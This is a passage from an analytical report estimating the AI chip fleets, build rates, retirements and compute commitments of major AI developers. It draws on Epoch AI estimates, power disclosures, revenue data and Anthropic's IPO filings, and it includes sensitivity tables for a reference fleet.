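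The estimate also needs rebasing, or recalculating from current data instead of extending last year's forecast, because small errors in a growth rate compound. If a forecaster assumes that the world's stock grows 2.3-fold a year but it actually grows 2.6-fold, a fleet with a fixed-share target is 12% too small after one year and 31% too small after three. Errors about software grow faster. A forecaster who assumes a threefold annual gain when the true gain is sixfold overstates the hardware needed for a fixed capability by a factor of two after one year and eight after three. Rebasing once a year is therefore a reasonable minimum, and a developer that depends on software estimates should update them every few months.

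A developer with a parity target needs more than one forecast, because its rivals' purchases set the frontier. A government could limit how much computing power developers use, or developers could agree to slow down. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also considers companies that keep building but release their models later. Released models would then be a poor guide to the frontier. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, an extra six-month delay would hide a doubling in their size.

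The final table gives the reference fleet's purchases over the next year in four scenarios. In all four, the fleet has grown 2.3-fold a year until now and chips last five years.

| Growth of the frontier over the year | Replacement | Growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21,000 | 0 | 21,000 |
| 1.5 times | 21,000 | 500,000 | 521,000 |
| 2.6 times | 21,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,621,000 |
| 4 times | 21,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,021,000 |

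Replacement purchases are the same in every scenario, but growth purchases range from zero to three million chips. The developer has to order the chips before it knows how much its rivals have bought. If it orders too few, the only quick way to make up the difference is to rent existing chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

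## Estimates for real developers

No AI developer publishes a list of the accelerators it uses, so outsiders estimate fleet sizes from chipmakers' revenue, electricity use and cloud spending. Most estimates give the size of a fleet on a given date. The hardware a developer acquired between two dates is the change in fleet size plus whatever left the fleet in between. Estimates by Epoch AI imply that the five developers it tracks added about 4.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, more than three times what they had at the start of the year.

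### Counting chips from revenue

In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's quarterly AI hardware revenue among the company's chip designs, using comments Nvidia makes with its results. It then divides each design's revenue by an estimated average price.

Nvidia earned $38.9 billion from AI computing in the twelve months to January 2024. In a simplified version of the calculation, if about 97% of that was hardware and 80% of the hardware was H100s, Nvidia sold roughly $30 billion of H100s. At Epoch AI's average price of $30,700, that is about a million chips.

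Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, a combined total about 2% lower than his. The model probably assigns too little revenue to Blackwell or overestimates Blackwell's price.

Estimates for other chips are weaker. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates their price from the cost of the parts. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36% in January 2026, mainly because it decided that Google had moved to newer designs sooner than it had assumed. In March it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. The cut removed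 about 740,000 H100-equivalents, equal to several years of replacements for the reference fleet.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales data. The data start in 2022 because Epoch judges that sales have grown so fast that older chips hardly matter. Nvidia's revenue supports this judgment. The company earned $11.3 billion from AI computing in the year to January 2023, enough to buy about 300,000 H100-equivalents at A100 prices. Even if it had sold as much in each of 2020 and 2021, the missing chips would be 2% of the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026. The same approach would be riskier for a single company that bought early and grew slowly.

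### OpenAI's fleet from its power use

OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely describe IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without the cooling. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of designs as Nvidia's sales about three months earlier, to allow time for installation. It then divides the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. That is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200, a Blackwell chip equivalent to 2.5 H100s.

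OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. If two-thirds of that power went to GB200s and the rest to H100s, OpenAI added about 415,000 GB200s and 298,000 H100s, or 1.35 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model gives nearly the same increase, from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI's power figures include cooling, its fleet was only a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

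OpenAI rents chips mostly on long-term contracts, and Epoch AI notes that SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical. If OpenAI's contracts last that long, almost no chips left its fleet in 2025, because it rented few before 2021. The next table shows the build rate under other assumptions about chip retirement.

| Retirement assumption | Chips retired in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Build rate in 2025 | Replacement share |
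|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year contracts | Almost none | 1.36 million | About 0% |
| Three-year contracts | At most 70,000 | 1.43 million | 5% |
| Proportional decay, 20% a year | 180,000 | 1.54 million | 12% |
| Proportional decay, 30% a year | 270,000 | 1.63 million | 17% |

The limit of 70,000 H100-equivalents comes from the power figures. Chips that OpenAI began renting in 2022 were part of its 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and 0.2 gigawatts of A100s is equivalent to about 69,000 H100s.

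Power figures do not capture hardware replacement. If OpenAI had replaced those A100s with GB200s, its power use would not have changed, but its fleet would have gained about 170,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the estimated total. This would also have raised its build rate for 2025.

Epoch AI checked the power method against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing spending by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the power method's 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, while the power method gives 384,000. By the spending method, OpenAI added 1.13 million in 2025, 16% fewer than by the power method. A build rate is the difference between two uncertain fleet estimates, so it is less certain than either estimate suggests.

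OpenAI's plans for 2026 provide another test. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing that year. If its fleet grew steadily from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, it spent about $2.07 per H100-equivalent-hour that year. At that price, $50 billion pays for an average of 2.75 million H100-equivalents during 2026. This implies a fleet of about 4.1 million by the end of the year and a build rate of 2.35 million.

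Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to quadruple, which would require 5.2 million additional H100-equivalents. OpenAI could afford that on $50 billion only if its average price fell to about $1.52 an hour per H100-equivalent. This is possible because Epoch AI estimates that large contracts signed in 2025 cost $1.20 to $1.50 an hour, but rental prices rose in 2026. Fourfold growth therefore looks optimistic unless OpenAI's older contracts fixed low prices for the new chips.

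### Five developers compared

Epoch AI uses different evidence for each developer. The table gives its central estimates in H100-equivalents, and the additions ignore retirement.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Added in 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.36 million | Disclosed power |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.16 million | Google's chips and DeepMind's share of them |
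| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.98 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.75 million | Meta's chips and the laboratory's share of them |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.43 million | Chip counts at known sites |

Epoch AI based its 2025 estimate for Anthropic on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. It gives the estimate a wide margin of error because OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. It also assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwell chips. The number of chips at Amazon's sites for Anthropic supports a total above one million. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2s, or 470,000 H100-equivalents.

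Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic for 2024, so it used the company's cloud spending of $2.5 billion. Part of the apparent 5.7-fold growth may therefore come from the change of method. Anthropic's spending grew only 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, though growth late in 2025 and cheaper chips could explain some of the difference.

Google and Meta own most of their chips, so Epoch AI starts from their purchases. It estimates that Google had bought 4.98 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 69% of them were running. Google said that about half of its AI computing served its cloud business, which also runs some DeepMind models for customers. Epoch AI infers from this and other evidence that DeepMind used about 46% of the total, but says the share could be from a third to two-thirds.

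SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because its parent company discloses how many chips it has at its two main sites near Memphis. In 2026 the parent rented one of the sites, Colossus 1, to Anthropic and agreed to rent about 280,000 H100-equivalents to Google from October. SpaceXAI therefore lost access to many working chips that were at most two years old, a kind of retirement that can't be predicted from failure rates.

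The estimates also depend on which chips are counted. Cloud companies run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts this computing power for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which does not pay for it. Including it could raise the estimate of OpenAI's fleet by up to a quarter.

### Meta's fleet

In November 2026, Rajgopal used public data to reconstruct the makeup of Meta's fleet of AI chips, to see how much an outsider could learn about the chips' age. He chose Meta because it had disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it owned and because it did not rent computing power to others. Every chip Meta buys therefore serves its own business, whereas some of Google's purchases serve cloud customers. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet so that others could change them.

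Public data include much more information on when Meta bought its chips than on when it retires them. Rajgopal separates a chip's value in use, the money it helps its owner earn, from its exit value, the price a buyer would pay. Value in use is the right basis for deciding whether to keep a chip, but outsiders can't observe it. For specialised equipment, exit value can be far below value in use, so a low second-hand price doesn't show that Meta has retired a chip. A reconstruction of Meta's fleet therefore has to assume a retirement rate.

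Epoch AI estimates that Meta had bought 829,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024 and 2.31 million by the end of 2025. These totals don't subtract retired hardware, so the difference of roughly 1.48 million is Meta's gross build rate for 2025. At the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of all the computing power Meta had bought was therefore less than a year old.

AI 2027's forecast cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that Meta had 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024, so at most about a quarter of its purchases were more than two years old at the end of 2025. If Meta had retired chips after three years, it would have lost only part of that quarter by then. Its fleet is still too young to settle the dispute about how long Meta's chips last.

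Meta's announced purchases suggest a faster pace from 2026. In February it agreed to buy up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips, according to The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*. If those chips do as much computation per watt as a GB200, six gigawatts of them would provide about 7.3 million H100-equivalents, or five years of purchases at the 2025 rate. However, Meta may buy less, and deliveries will take several years.

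Meta has also begun to rent computing hardware. Epoch AI puts its publicly reported cloud deals from 2025 at $7 billion to $8 billion a year once they are fully running. At about $1.34 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 of them, which an estimate based on Meta's own purchases would not include. Meta plans to make more chips of its own design, which Epoch AI's totals exclude because Meta had few of them in 2025.

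### The retirements implied by AI 2027

The AI 2027 forecast, published in April 2025, gives the world's yearly production of AI computing power and the stock available at the end of each year. It does not list retirements, but they equal the opening stock plus production minus the closing stock. All quantities in the table are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Opening stock | Production | Closing stock | Implied retirements | Share of opening stock |
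|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 2025 | 8.5 | 11 | 18 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 2026 | 18 | 25 | 40 | 3 | 17% |
| 2027 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

AI 2027 implies that 5 million H100-equivalents retire from 2024 to 2026, more than the stock of 4 million at the start of 2024. Some chips made in 2024 must therefore retire by the end of 2026, before they are three years old. But it also implies that no chips retire in 2027, when most of the chips made in 2024 would turn three. Rounding probably explains much of the inconsistency, since a small change in the stock makes a large difference to retirements. If 17% of the opening stock retired in 2027, the year would end with about 93 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million.

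The production forecast was close to later estimates. Before subtracting retired hardware, forecast cumulative production by the end of 2025 is 20 million H100-equivalents, the same as Epoch AI's later estimate of sales. The leading developer's forecast average use in 2025 was one million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 900,000.

The forecast was less accurate about cost. It predicted that the leading developer would spend $12.5 billion on computing in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026, but OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

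AI 2027 projects that the leading developer's fleet will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, because the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.25 and the developer's share of it by a factor of 1.5. At that pace, a developer with one million H100-equivalents adds 2.4 million in a year for growth alone. If it also retired 17% of its opening stock, it would need another 170,000 as replacements, or about 7% of the total it acquires that year.

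### How renting changes the calculation

For a developer that rents, new contracts count as purchases and expiring contracts as retirements. The cloud company, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists as the owner, bears the cost of failed chips and decides when to scrap old ones.

A developer that rents the whole reference fleet on five-year contracts, with start dates spread evenly over time, must sign new contracts for 200,000 H100-equivalents each year to keep its fleet at one million. If 4% of the chips fail each year, the cloud company has to buy about 221,000 a year to supply that fleet. For the same fleet, an estimate based on the cloud company's purchases would therefore give a higher build rate than one based on the developer's contracts.

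If the developer renewed half of its contracts for two more years, the average chip would stay for six years and the developer would need new contracts for only 167,000 H100-equivalents a year.

Some contracts can also end early. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX runs to 2029, but the terms allow cancellation from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Losing Colossus 1 would remove about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. A cancellation could therefore affect how much hardware Anthropic must buy over the next year more than any plausible failure rate would.

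Suppliers can also take on part of the risk when a developer leases chips. In October 2026, a group of banks and investors agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment, which a new company will lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

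If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA notes that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs are.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's IPO filings give the clearest view of a developer's future computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. An estimate of its build rate based only on its capital spending would therefore miss nearly all of the capacity it is adding.

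Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totalled $900.9 billion by November, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table includes the $70.7 billion in the $451.6 billion. This assumption fits Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which reports that about half of the total falls due by 2030.

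| Period | Committed payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The payments it has contracted to make over the following year are 1.8 times that annual rate. The middle of that year comes seven and a half months after the middle of the third quarter, so the payments imply that its computing will grow about 2.5 times a year if prices stay the same. That is close to the growth of the world's stock and well below the fourfold growth that Epoch AI expected of Anthropic in 2026.

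Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so it had probably already signed for most of the capacity that will arrive in the year to September 2027. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, Anthropic also disclosed in its filing that it may pay $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed dollar amount, which the total excludes.

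The number of chips these payments would rent is much less certain because prices vary widely. At $1.34 an hour for each H100-equivalent, $70.7 billion would rent an average of 6 million for a year. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which is about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At that price, the same money would rent 1.8 million.

The lower price is probably closer to Anthropic's average, because at $4.50 its third-quarter spending would have paid for about one million H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025. Some of the $70.7 billion may also be for power, buildings or equipment that arrives later, so 6 million is an upper estimate.

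Anthropic's agreements for electrical capacity offer a check that doesn't depend on prices. In an announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor, Anthropic listed deals with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and Broadcom for another five. At the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, ten gigawatts would power about 8.7 million H100-equivalents, seven times that fleet. Quadrupling its computing power in 2026 would add about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and the two deals would cover about two and a half years of adding hardware at that pace. Newer chips would provide more computing power from the same electricity.

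Signed contracts also limit how fast a fleet can shrink. In the earlier example of a fixed capability, a developer bought nothing while better software reduced the hardware it needed. Anthropic could not do that in 2027 or 2028, because it must pay for most of its contracted capacity whether it uses it or not. Its customers, however, can mostly leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a risk to Anthropic's profits. If demand fell, Anthropic would have to sublet capacity or find other uses for the chips.

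Anthropic may expect to need at least as much computing after 2030, even though its committed payments fall. Its TPU leases last five years, while some of its power deals last twenty, according to Global Data Center Hub. Leases on TPUs that arrive in 2027 will therefore end in 2032, when Anthropic will still be paying for the electricity. It could replace the chips three times before a twenty-year power deal expired. The $900.9 billion total excludes those later leases, so it understates the cost of keeping the capacity running until 2045.

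### The reference fleet with each input varied

The reference fleet, which has one million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, can show how much each uncertain input affects that year's purchases. The calculation assumes that every chip stays in service for exactly the average time. The fleet either stays the same size or continues to grow steadily at the rate shown, as it has in previous years.

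| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service life | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Yearly growth of the fleet | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| Yearly rise in performance per dollar | 1.35 times | 1.49 times | 1.66 times |

The central growth rate keeps the fleet's share of the world's computing power constant, and the high rate is the leading developers' recent pace. Price estimates start from the GB200, which Epoch AI estimates cost $33,000 to $42,000 in 2025, or about $14,700 per H100-equivalent. Two years of price improvement lower that to $6,600 in 2027 at the central rate, $8,100 at the low rate and $5,300 at the high rate.

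With central values and no growth, the developer buys 200,000 H100-equivalents. If chips become 35% faster and 40% more energy-efficient each year, that is about 43,000 chips, which cost $1.3 billion and need 84 megawatts, including power for the rest of the server equipment. With growth of 2.6 times, the developer buys 1.61 million H100-equivalents, or about 350,000 chips, which cost $10.7 billion and need 680 megawatts. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values.

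| Input changed | Purchases, no growth | Cost, no growth | Purchases, current growth | Cost, current growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | $1.3 billion | 1,614,000 | $10.7 billion |
| Service life of 3 years | 333,000 | $2.2 billion | 1,697,000 | $11.2 billion |
| Service life of 6 years | 167,000 | $1.1 billion | 1,605,000 | $10.6 billion |
| Performance per dollar up 1.35 times a year | 200,000 | $1.6 billion | 1,614,000 | $13.0 billion |
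| Performance per dollar up 1.66 times a year | 200,000 | $1.1 billion | 1,614,000 | $8.6 billion |
| Fleet growth of 1.5 times a year | Not applicable | Not applicable | 576,000 | $3.8 billion |
| Fleet growth of 4 times a year | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3,003,000 | $19.9 billion |

When the fleet doesn't grow, service life matters most. It changes both purchases and cost by a factor of two, while hardware improvement changes cost by a factor of 1.5 and doesn't affect purchases measured in H100-equivalents.

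Chip life is probably shorter when hardware improves faster, because developers have more reason to retire old chips. A three-year life with fast improvement costs $1.8 billion a year, and a six-year life with slow improvement costs $1.3 billion. If chip life and the rate of improvement were independent, the range would be much wider, from $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion.

At the current pace of growth, the growth rate has by far the largest effect, changing purchases and cost by a factor of about five. Choosing a three-year instead of a six-year hardware life changes them by only 6%. Assuming proportional decay instead of a fixed five-year life would raise purchases by 20%.

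If the target covers only chips fit for frontier training, the calculation should replace the service life with the frontier lives Epoch AI measured, which ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years for recent designs. As the frontier life rises from 2.3 to 4.5 years, annual purchases fall from 435,000 to 222,000 for a constant fleet, but only from 1.80 million to 1.62 million for a fleet that grows 2.6-fold a year.

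The price is the next largest uncertainty for a growing developer. If the 2026 shortage cancelled both years of price declines, an H100-equivalent would still cost $14,700 in 2027, and that year's purchases would cost $23.7 billion instead of $10.7 billion.

Even for a developer with a constant fleet, a small change in target fleet size can affect purchases more than everything else in the table. Growing the fleet by 20% in 2027 would require another 200,000 H100-equivalents, doubling the developer's purchases. Shortening chip life from five years to three would add 133,000.
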